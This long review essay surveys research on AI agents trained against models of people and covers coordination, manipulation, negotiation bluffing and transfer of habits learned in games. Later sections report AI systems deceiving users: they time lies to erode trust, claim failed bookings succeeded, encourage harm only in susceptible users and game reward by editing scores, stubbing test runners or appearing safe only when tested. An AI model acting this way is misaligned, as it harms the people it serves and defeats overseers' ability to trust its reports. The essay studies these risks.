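Researchers trained one agent by self-play and another within a population of agents. For a third, they recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to copy what the people did. The third agent then learned to earn as much as possible with that network as its partner. This counts as exploitation-seeking training, but the agent doesn't learn to exploit its partner, because its partner gains whenever it does.

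Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one of the agents. Those who played with the agent trained on the human model scored significantly higher than those who played with either of the others. That agent did better in three kitchens and about equally well in the other two, where the human model was poor. In some kitchens, it did better with a person than two people did together.

The self-play agents were rigid, like the clockwise-moving cook that a rational attacker exposed. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. In another kitchen, they always took the same route to the counter, even when somebody was standing in it. Players could learn these habits and stay out of the way. So a self-play agent can be a bad partner even when its next action is highly predictable, because the person has to discover its habits and do all the adapting.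 Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap between agents was smaller with people than in simulations because people adapt in this way.

The agent trained on the human model sometimes led and sometimes followed. It kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to the soup, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions. This probably makes its next action harder to guess from habit alone, yet people worked better with it.

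Training with the human model may help simply because the model behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, which prepares an agent for more situations, whether or not the model resembles people. Carroll and colleagues raise this alternative explanation but think it unlikely, because population training should have had the same effect and did not.

Later work gives more support to training with varied partners instead of human data. Fictitious Co-Play, described in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), uses no human data. It trains an agent with many self-play partners saved at different stages of learning, so their skill varies. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that this method works well with people in Overcooked. A wide enough range of partners may therefore replace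 some of the human data.

Models of human players also miss some of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how the two cooks divided the cooking and the deliveries in recorded human games and in games played by the learned models. People divided the work in ways that the models never did. An agent that does well with such a model may then meet a person who behaves unlike anything in its training. This is also a reason to distrust tests that use such models in place of people.

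Newer methods try to fill the gaps with generative models, which can produce many different partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* builds these models from simulated players, records of human play, or both. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) adds adversarial training and tests its agents with 40 people in the two most complex kitchens. Both papers measure how well the agents coordinate with people and what people think of them.

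Developers can also help people predict an agent without making its behaviour more regular. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) adds a program that forecasts the agent's next few moves and draws them on the screen as fading arrows. If the arrows point right, right and up, the person may conclude that the agent is taking its onion to the pot in the top-left corner. The display would not help an equilibrium agent in a competitive game, because showing its next action would defeat the purpose of randomising.

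### Hanabi: what people call predictable

Hanabi players build stacks of cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own, and they can communicate only through a few permitted hints. Their score therefore depends almost entirely on whether they understand each other's actions.

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had people play Hanabi with a hand-written program and with an agent that had learned to work with unfamiliar partners. The scores did not differ significantly, but people disliked the learned agent. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found it unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy, even when the team did well.

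In the 2025 study, Siu and colleagues tried to find out which properties of an agent lead to such judgements. They had 241 people play four games each with two of eight agents. The players then rated each agent on six statements, including "the bot is predictable" and "I trust the bot to do the right thing", and the researchers added up the answers to get one teamwork rating.

Some of the best ratings went to learned agents trained by off-belief learning. This method starts with an agent that relies only on the facts of the game and does not use conventions to interpret its partner's moves. The next agent learns to play with a partner of that kind, and so on for up to four levels. The training uses no human data. The agents probably earned high ratings because their hints mean roughly what they appear to mean.

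The fourth-level agent also scored highest with copies of itself, at 24.2 points, so an agent can do well in self-play and still be a good partner for people. It averaged only 13.5 with the other programs. Agents trained with Other-Play and Any-Play averaged 16.4 and 16.1 with them, but people rated both agents low. Any-Play resembles Fictitious Co-Play, so Fictitious Co-Play's success in Overcooked may not carry over to games that depend on hints.

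Siu and colleagues also correlated the ratings with measurements of each agent. Leaving out an agent that moved at random, they found:

| Measurement | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Variety of the agent's actions | 0.30 |
| Score in games with people | 0.20 |
| Score with copies of itself | 0.17 |
| Score with other programs | 0.05 (not significant) |

People gave slightly higher ratings to agents with more varied actions. An agent that does many different things can still be predictable, because each action may make sense in its situation. These correlations are rough because the variety score is the same for everyone who played with a given agent, which leaves only seven agents to compare, however many people took part.

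Obvious mistakes annoyed people most. Players could press a button when a move looked questionable, and 43% of the presses that followed a played card were for cards that the agent already knew could not be played. Siu and colleagues suggest that people will also lose trust over good moves that look like mistakes, and that developers should either train an agent to avoid such moves or explain them to people beforehand. Equilibrium training does not account for how a move looks to people, so an agent trained that way would make such a move whenever it increased the agent's expected reward.

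This evidence concerns how predictable an agent feels, not how well people can predict it. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops better questionnaires for such impressions, partly using data from 94 people who played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based program and a reinforcement learner. A test of prediction would need players to write down the agent's next move before they see it.

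### When people adapt to the agent

People who learn to predict an agent may use that knowledge against it. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2023) studied this with simulated traffic. In each encounter, a self-driving vehicle and a human driver each choose to drive cautiously or aggressively. The human drivers gradually move toward whichever choice has earned them more. Unlike the vehicles' designers, they don't account for the small risk of a crash.

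At a junction with stop signs, the payoffs and risks are:

| Driver's choice | Vehicle's choice | Driver's reward | Vehicle's reward | Risk per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0.00078 |
| Aggressive | Cautious | 96.8 | 17.9 | 0.00109 |
| Cautious | Aggressive | 17.9 | 96.8 | 0.00109 |
| Aggressive | Aggressive | −69.2 | −69.2 | 0.00147 |

A vehicle that always yields is safest at first, but drivers learn that pushing in earns them 96.8 instead of 65.5, and eventually they all do it. In this game's equilibrium, both sides are cautious 74% of the time, because at that rate each side earns the same from caution as from aggression.

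Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues propose a policy that makes use of this tipping point. If vehicles are cautious slightly less than 74% of the time, caution pays better for drivers, so they all become cautious. The long-run results follow from the payoffs above:

| Vehicle's policy | Drivers who end up cautious | Risk per encounter | Driver's reward | Vehicle's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 0% | 0.00109 | 97 | 18 |
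| Equilibrium | 74% | 0.00095 | 53 | 53 |
| Just below the tipping point | 100% | 0.00086 | 53 | 74 |

At the stop signs, the equilibrium policy is safer than always yielding but less safe than the proposed policy. In two lane-changing situations, it is the worst of the three on both risk and reward. In the equilibrium for an ordinary lane change, both sides drive aggressively almost all the time.

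This is partly because Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues calculate the equilibrium from rewards alone, without counting crashes. An equilibrium policy might behave quite differently if the payoffs included the risk of a crash. The study is therefore better evidence against leaving safety out of the payoffs than against seeking an equilibrium.

The drivers were all simulated, followed simple equations and had only two choices. Some experiments with real people do support the same conclusion. The paper cites one in which bots always cooperated with the people in a network, and most of the people eventually stopped cooperating with them. In another, people cooperated less once they realised they were dealing with a machine.

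The proposed policy lowers the risk for everyone, but only the vehicles earn more reward than they would at equilibrium. They do so by steering drivers into giving way, using a model of how people learn. Drivers earn 53 per encounter, exactly what they would earn at equilibrium and much less than the 97 they get from a vehicle that always yields.

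## What agents learn when trained against models of people

The drivers in the traffic study followed simple equations. A developer can instead fit a model to records of real people's behavior, freeze it, and train an agent to maximize its own reward when interacting with that model. The Overcooked agent trained this way became a good partner because the person gained whenever it did. If the agent is instead rewarded for getting a person's money, votes or approval, this training comes closest to teaching it to exploit people.

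### Steering choices by placing rewards

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built agents of this kind, which they call adversaries, in three steps:

1. They recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from the history so far.
2. They froze that network and trained a reinforcement learner to steer its choices toward a goal.
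3. They ran the trained adversary on new people recruited online.

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) describes one of the tasks. A person chooses between two squares 100 times and earns a cent each time the chosen square shows a smiley face. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares carry this reward, to make the person prefer a target square. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it can't simply put more rewards on the target.

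Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their model to 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target square 70% of the time. In simulations against the model, the adversary puts rewards on the target when the player is likely to choose it, and uses up the other square's rewards when the player is unlikely to choose that one. Some simulated players try the other square once, find nothing and go back to the target. The adversary then puts a reward on the other square, which they have just left.

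The adversary's success depends on having the right model of the chooser. The version trained on the human model got a standard learning algorithm to choose the target only 55% of the time. A version trained on that algorithm got it to choose the target 73% of the time, but reached only 58% against the human model. Dan and Loewenstein had found something similar in simulations, where a schedule optimised for the right model produced a 64% preference, compared with 55% for a simple hand-made schedule and 53% for one optimised for the wrong model.

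However, a handwritten rule can steer people about as strongly as the trained adversary did. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe the rule they wrote to win a competition on the same task. It rewards the target in a regular pattern with slowly growing gaps, and breaks off the pattern whenever the person tries the other square. The 262 people who faced it chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the trained adversary's figure. People who split their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for everyone else, so following the pattern probably cost people money.

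In another of Dezfouli and colleagues' tasks, people press a key when they see a common shape and hold back when they see a rare one. The adversary was trained against a model built from 770 people's data. It could choose only when the rare shapes appeared, and it received no information about the person. It placed more of the rare shapes toward the end of the 350 trials, when people make more mistakes, but kept them spread out so that people would not become alert. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random times.

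Some people are much easier to steer than others. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) fitted even smaller networks to behaviour in these two kinds of task and measured where each person's preference settles when their choices go unrewarded. This measurement, taken before any manipulation, predicted how far the adversary would move the person (correlation −0.60). The people who resisted, about 36%, had started out nearly indifferent between the options. George and colleagues propose fitting such a network to each user's activity logs so that an auditor can spot drift that ordinary use would not produce. A manipulator could use the same measurement to decide whom to target.

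In both tasks, the adversary controlled the person's surroundings, so it was more like an app that decides when to hand out rewards than a player who has to bargain for them.

### Negotiators trained against an imitation of people

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to bargain. Two players exchange messages to divide a set of books, hats and balls. The whole set is worth 10 points to each player, but neither knows how much each item is worth to the other. Both get nothing if they fail to agree.

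The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a network to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to train a copy to score as many points as possible against the original. They call this self-play, but the original is frozen, so it is exploitation-seeking training in the sense used here. Some agents also planned ahead by drafting ten possible messages, simulating five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sending the message with the best average result.

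Each agent then negotiated with the imitation and with people, who believed they were talking to another person:

| Agent | Score against the imitation | Score with people | People's score | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

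Reinforcement learning made the agent much better at beating the model imitating people, but slightly worse at earning points in negotiations with people themselves. The trained agents tended to repeat the same demand in new words, which worked on the imitation model, but people often accepted no deal rather than give in. People scored 5.8 with the plain imitation model and 4.2 with the most heavily optimised agent, mostly because so many negotiations with that agent failed.

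The agents also learned to pretend to want items that were worthless to them so that they could concede them later. In a published example, the agent valued only the two hats. It first asked for everything except the ball, and the person refused. It then asked for just the hats and offered the rest, including the four books. The agent scored all 10 of its possible points and the person scored 6. The person might have scored 8 by holding out for one hat, but believed the agent was already giving something up.

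Lewis and colleagues say they found numerous cases like this, but they don't report a rate or compare how often each agent did it. The example comes from the agent that also planned ahead, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. Nobody programmed the tactic, and the agent saw few examples of it because the people in the data were generally honest.

Average winnings can also hide large differences between people. *Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026) compares two agents in a bidding contest, both trained on about 104,000 decisions by 206 pairs of people. The first imitates typical play. The second gives more weight to decisions that earned more than average, but is penalised for straying far from the imitation. Over 30 rounds against people, the second agent gained 171 points on average and the first lost 12. But the second agent's median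 was −85 and the first's was −102, so their typical matches differed little, and a minority of very profitable matches must account for most of the gap in averages.

### Using a team's trust against it

An agent can also exploit how people decide whom to believe. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In every round, the students discussed their answers, then divided points among themselves and the AI according to whom they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to players with the right answer.

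For the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. In the last fifteen, it tried to lower the team's score without the students knowing. It used a model of how the students' trust would change after right and wrong answers to work out when a lie would do the most damage. Lying too often would reduce the trust that made its lies effective. When it lied, it copied the answer of the most accurate student so far, if that student was wrong that round, so that the wrong answer looked well supported.

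Musaffar and colleagues tested two trust models. The AI used a neural network trained on human data against 13 teams, and the teams' scores fell significantly compared with the first ten rounds (p < 0.01). Against the other 12, it used a simpler formula from psychology that counts past successes and failures. Scores also fell, but the drop could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). The neural network did significantly more damage than the formula, which suggests that an attacker is more dangerous when its model of people is more accurate.

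Teams did learn to distrust the AI, but only after it had done much of its damage, and they didn't learn to rely more on their best player. The experiment had no comparison group in which the AI made equally many mistakes at random times, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the timing of the lies and how much from the AI being less accurate. The AI was also rewarded for hurting the team, so the experiment shows what an agent with a good model of trust can do, but is weaker evidence about what an agent would learn from trying to make money.

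### Training language models on users' approval

Developers can train language models on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that millions of people already give. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what this might teach a model. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies. Over several rounds, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

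Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a flight and the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing, so the model learned to encourage them.

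Most real users would probably not reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. A small group, whose background descriptions implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded good advice. Even when the susceptible group was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. It also did this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

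A simple calculation with invented scores shows why such a small group matters. Suppose a susceptible user gives +1 for encouragement and −1 for good advice, and everyone else does the opposite:

| Model's behaviour | Average score with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | −0.96 |
| Advises everyone well | 0.96 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 1.00 |

Giving good advice scores highest for a model that treats all users alike, but a model that can tell them apart scores slightly higher by harming the susceptible ones, however few there are.

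This is targeted manipulation, like a bluff aimed at a timid poker player, and it depends on what information the model can get about a person. Williams and colleagues point out that models usually have no information about the individual paid raters who judge their answers, so training on those ratings can teach only tricks that work on raters in general. Feedback from users is riskier because the conversation gives the model information about the user.

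The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model switched from lying to subtler attempts to talk the user out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

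No real users took part, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. The study shows that a learning method can find and target susceptible users if those users reward it for harmful behaviour, but it can't show how many real users would do so.

### Sales, votes and engagement

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to win over an audience with sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote competing versions of each text, and 20 simulated readers each chose the one they preferred. The model was then trained on the majority's favourite. In a second training method, it also learned to predict the readers' reasons.

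The readers were copies of GPT-4o-mini playing characters with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The prompts told the writing models to stay faithful to the facts. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked the sales pitches for unfair or deceptive practices, and checked the campaign statements and posts for figures that did not appear in the source. These are the results of the second version of the training:

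| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The flagged share rose in five of the six cases, but most changes were small. Qwen sent about four more deceptive sales pitches per 1,024 messages, and its sales hardly improved. Llama became both more accurate and more popular on social media, so winning over this audience didn't always require false claims.

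The paper's best-known figures, from its abstract, make the trade-off look simpler than it was. They pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different versions of the training, and the version with the 6.3% gain raised deception by 5.7%. The election figures also combine the gain from one model with the harm from the other.

The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Training still raised win rates and increased deceptive sales pitches by 18% on average relative to the untrained models. Invented figures in campaign statements did not increase on average.

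In one part of the study, real people compared sales pitches from the trained and untrained versions of Llama. They preferred the trained version's pitches in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% rate with simulated readers. So what the model had learned about persuasion carried over to people, although El and Zou treated the choices as independent when they came from only 38 participants. El and Zou did not test whether people preferred the false pitches in particular.

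This training has features of both equilibrium-seeking and exploitation-seeking training. The competing messages came from the same model, which resembles self-play, but the audience stayed fixed and never learned to distrust exaggeration. As with the bidders who competed for contracts, an equilibrium between sellers would not protect their customers.

### The missing equilibrium-trained agent

None of these experiments includes an agent trained toward equilibrium. They compare the trained agent with an imitation of people, with random timing, or with the same agent before training or before its attack. These comparisons show that optimising against a model of people can make an agent treat them worse, but not that equilibrium-seeking training would have made it treat them better.

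Equilibrium-seeking training might not have prevented the deception in every case. A negotiator at equilibrium might also feign interest in worthless books, since this is much like a general bluff. Singling out gullible users is harder to explain as equilibrium behavior because the deception is targeted.

The comparison would also need to include models given neither kind of training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between frontier models that ran competing vending machine businesses in a simulation. It classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims, although the study didn't train the models or instruct them to deceive.

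An equilibrium-trained negotiator may be hard to build. Lewis and colleagues froze one of their two agents because, when both learned, their messages drifted away from human language. To apply equilibrium training to a chatbot trained on approval, someone would first have to specify what the user really gains or loses from each reply.

Dezfouli and colleagues ran a different controlled comparison with people, using a trust game of ten rounds. In each round, a person receives 20 units and can send some of them to the adversary. The researchers triple the amount sent, and the adversary returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of it. They fitted a model to 232 people who had played with a partner that made random repayments, then used the same learning algorithm to train two adversaries against that model. One adversary was rewarded for its own profit, while the other was penalized for the gap between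 the two players' total earnings.

The profit-seeking adversary, tested on 209 people, repaid generously at first to win their trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When people invested very little early on, it sometimes returned 75% to encourage them. The fair adversary, tested on 155 people, earned significantly less. It repaid more, people increased their investments over the rounds, and the gap between its earnings and theirs was significantly smaller.

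The fair adversary also had to influence people to reach its goal. If a person sends x units and gets back a share r of the tripled amount, the person ends the round with 20 − x + 3xr and the adversary with 3x(1 − r). These are equal when

r = (4x − 20) / 6x

Repaying one third leaves both players with 20 units if the person sends 10, and repaying half leaves both with 30 if the person sends all 20. If the person sends less than 5, the adversary earns less than the person even if it keeps everything. It therefore used high early repayments to raise small investments, much as the profit-seeking adversary did, and then shared the proceeds.

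Training an agent to maximise its reward against a detailed model of people's habits therefore doesn't have to produce exploitation. Changing the agent's goal made a large difference here, where its partners were people. Garcia Segura and colleagues found the same when they changed their shaper's payoffs, though its partner was a program. Neither experiment varied the method, so the training target could matter as well.

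The fair goal measured only the gap between the two players' earnings, so a round that left both with 15 units scored as highly as one that left both with 30. The adversary still steered people without their knowledge, even though it had no reason under this goal to take more than an equal share.

According to game theory, an equilibrium-trained adversary would keep whatever people sent it, starting in the first round. As in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, it would gain nothing by cooperating at the end, so it would have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Anyone who trusted it would lose money immediately, but it would not use early generosity to get them to send more. Dezfouli and colleagues did not train such an adversary, so nobody knows whether people would have kept more of their money with it than with the profit-seeking one.

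## Whether habits learned in games carry over to other tasks

The adversaries in the trust game could only play that game. A developer who trains a language model on a bargaining game, however, may later release it as a general assistant. Habits it learned while bargaining could then affect the advice it gives or the software it writes. Most of the harm described so far, such as the deceptive sales pitches that El and Zou counted, appeared in the task the agent had trained on.

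Training can improve a model's skills, such as working out odds, or change its inclinations, such as how readily it puts itself first. The safety question is mostly about inclinations, but the main experiments with zero-sum self-play measured skills.

### From defection to selfishness

*Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, by Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, tests exploitation-seeking training most directly. They used reinforcement learning to maximise a language model's payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, which is the best response to an opponent that always cooperates.

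They then gave the model three tests from research on social preferences:

- In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say in the matter.
- Social value orientation measures how people divide money between themselves and someone else. Suppose the choice is between 85 each, and 100 for oneself with 50 for the other. A cooperative person takes the equal split, which has the larger total, and an individualist takes the 100. Someone who would rather have 85 against the other's 15 than 85 each is competitive, because they give up nothing for themselves and only widen the gap.
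- The Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire asks people how far they agree with statements about wanting to be admired and about looking down on rivals.

After training, the model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than before. The dictator game is probably the best evidence that its inclinations changed, since there is no opponent to outwit and no later round in which generosity could be rewarded. The questionnaire is weaker evidence because a model's answers about itself may not match what it does. All the tests concern how much weight the model gives to others, and a model that shares less money does not necessarily lie more or look for people's weaknesses.

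The comparison with the untrained model shows that this training changed the model's behaviour, but not that the fixed opponent caused the change. Piche and colleagues found that self-play also ends in defection in this game, so an agent trained toward equilibrium might become just as selfish. An agent trained to exploit a tit-for-tat player, however, would learn to cooperate. If the habit of defecting carries over to other tasks, whether the opponent retaliates may matter more than the training target. A matched test would train copies of one model in all three ways and then have each play the dictator game, but no known study has done this.

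### Cheating that spreads a little or a lot

A model can also exploit flaws in its training environment, with no other player involved. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tests this with four "vulnerability games". Each contains a loophole that raises the reward:

| Loophole | What models learned to do |
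|---|---|
| Some situations look like tests and others don't | Appear safe only in the ones that look like tests |
| An automatic metric stands in for quality | Copy text that raises the metric |
| The model can edit the field that holds its score | Change the score |
| The model evaluates its own answers | Overstate how often they are correct |

The models used the loopholes without being told to. In some cases their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer who watched only the usual scores would not have noticed. IBM Research explains in *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* that a well-designed reward does not rule this out, because the environment may still contain a shortcut.

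*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that learned exploits carried over to other tasks in "structured but limited ways". They also passed from a capable model to others trained on its outputs, so a model could acquire an exploitative habit without ever training in the flawed environment. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning were more persistent than those learned by imitation.

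Other experiments found much broader effects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained models to imitate insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar effect from reinforcement learning. When a grader rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, they became increasingly misaligned in many areas. The effect was stronger in models without safety training.

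Models can learn to cheat without starting to misbehave in other ways. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on many coding tasks that had exploitable tests. GPT-OSS-120B learned, for example, to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, mainly when the tasks involved coding or had a fairly obvious way to raise the score. The trained models showed essentially no new misbehaviour on tests of sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and interference with monitoring.

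The same two models did become broadly misaligned when researchers trained them to imitate bad examples, so they were not immune. Reinforcement learning may have taught them a collection of tricks rather than a general willingness to do harm, or it may have been too weak or too focused on software to have a wider effect.

The selfishness that Jiao and colleagues found falls somewhere between these results. It carried over to tests with different rules from the training game, but those tests involve much the same choice between one's own gain and someone else's. All the loophole experiments trained models against a fixed environment, and none included a self-play version for comparison.

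### What carries over from self-play

On the self-play side, the closest work to the bargaining experiments is *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024). It uses the game in which two players divide books, hats and balls, and changes what the players are rewarded for. To see how this works, suppose each player's reward is its own points plus λ times its partner's points. A deal worth 10 points to one player and 6 to the other then pays:

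| λ | First player | Second player | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | Fully cooperative |
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Mixed |
| −1 | 4 | −4 | Zero-sum |

For each objective, the researchers had a model play against itself, filtered the games, and trained the model to imitate the ones they kept, repeating this over several rounds. In self-play, the trained models earned 14 to 17 times the reward of the untrained models. When playing with people, they earned 2.5 to 6 times as much as the untrained models, in both cooperation and competition.

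These multiples are large partly because the untrained models scored so low. A player can earn at most 10 points in this game, so a model whose score rose fourteenfold must have started at about 0.7 or less. Some of the improvement may come from learning to close a deal. Still, the gains carried over to negotiations with people, unlike those of the earlier negotiator trained by reinforcement learning against a frozen model that imitated people.

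The two experiments are not closely matched, because they were run seven years apart with very different models and learning methods. The comparison between objectives within the newer study is better controlled, but it varies the payoffs and keeps self-play throughout. It is also hard to tell from a score how a negotiator earned it, since clear offers and well-placed lies can both raise it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, did compare self-play with fixed opponents. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, on Kuhn poker and then measured its average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning:

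| Training on Kuhn poker | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Imitating a larger model's winning games | 37.4% |
| Playing a fixed opponent, Mistral-Small-3 | 29.6% |
| Playing a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 33.4% |
| Self-play | 43.4% |

Self-play improved reasoning, while training against a fixed opponent made it slightly worse. Liu and colleagues argue that a model learns to exploit a fixed opponent's patterns, but has to reason when it plays a copy of itself that keeps improving. They point out that the model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini, raised its win rate from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model won only 51 or 52% of its games against a slightly earlier copy of itself.

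These win rates don't prove the proposed explanation, because a model that simply got better at poker would also win more often against an opponent that never changes. The opponent's strength may also matter. A model that loses every game early in training learns little about which of its moves were good, whereas a copy of itself is always about equally strong. The comparison is fairly well matched, since the starting model and game were the same, but the opponents differed in skill as well as in whether they learned.

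Although the model trained only against itself, it still tried to profile its opponent. In one published example, it held the jack and wrote that the other player had won earlier rounds with a king, so a bet might exploit that player's readiness to call. This is the wrong adjustment, since a bluff makes money from players who fold, but it is an attempt at targeted deception.

None of the eight benchmarks tests honesty. The nearest thing in the study is a game called Truth and Deception, in which one player tries to talk the other into choosing a false statement. The untrained model won 49.6% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, and models trained by self-play on a single game did much better:

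| Model | Win rate in Truth and Deception |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.6% |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 75.5% |
| Self-play on tic-tac-toe | 79.9% |
| Self-play on Kuhn poker | 81.6% |
| Self-play on a negotiation game | 82.8% |

Most of the gain probably came from a general improvement in following instructions and reasoning rather than from practice at bluffing. Tic-tac-toe has no hidden information or bluffing, yet training on it helped almost as much as training on poker. Win rates also don't measure whether the model would deceive someone outside a game that calls for deception.

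*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 29 families of games, including SPIRAL's three. A language model writes new two-player zero-sum games within fixed templates for board games, betting games and negotiations. A second model then writes its own version of each game from the same description, and the developers reject the game if the two versions ever give different results.

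Qwen3-4B-Base first imitated a larger model playing these games against itself, which raised its average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%. Its own self-play then raised the average to 64.9%, so most of the improvement came from imitation. A separate test of the imitation stage kept the number of example games the same but drew them from 23 families of games instead of 4, which raised the average from 59.1% to 63.5%.

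The 13 benchmarks cover mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects. One of them, Web of Lies, consists of logic puzzles about who is telling the truth and does not test the model's own honesty. GameSmith therefore provides good evidence that skills carry over from zero-sum games, but none about honesty or the treatment of people. It also has no version trained against fixed opponents for comparison.

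That gap matters more as the range of games grows. If variety helps skills carry over to other tasks, it might also help habits such as bluffing carry over. But the coding experiments raise the possibility that a model facing many different loopholes learns separate tricks instead of one general tendency.

### Deception in games with hidden roles

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to the safety question because they tested for lying outside the games. They trained Qwen3 models on three games in which some players hide which side they are on. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves know each other's roles and try to hide them from four villagers, who discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to execute.

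The models first imitated winning play by stronger models, then learned from wins and losses. In the main experiment, the learning model controlled one player, with frozen copies of itself as teammates, against a team run by a frozen Gemma-3-27B. In a self-play version, it controlled both teams. After 40 steps, the two versions won 68.1% and 68.6% against Gemma on the training games, although the self-play version had never faced Gemma before.

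Later in training, the model trained against a fixed opponent did better. After 180 steps, it won 54.4% of its games across three types of game it had never trained on. The self-play version reached 42.8% at step 40 and broke down near step 90, when its answers ran on until they hit the length limit.

This seems to contradict SPIRAL, where self-play carried over better, but the two studies measured different things. The advantage He and colleagues found for training against a fixed opponent is also less certain than it looks. They chose the 180-step version because it did best on the unfamiliar games. When they repeated the training, the model scored 38.1% at 180 steps, slightly below its score before reinforcement learning. The self-play version scored 42.8%, close to the 43.0% average of ten smaller runs against the fixed opponent after 60 steps. The clearest difference is that self-play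 broke down and the other runs didn't.

The games reward deception, and training against Gemma changed how the model deceived. When it was on the hidden side, the share of its speeches that accused a player it knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 34%, while statements it knew to be false fell from 13% to 8%. Other players can check a false statement against the record of the game, but they usually can't disprove a suspicion.

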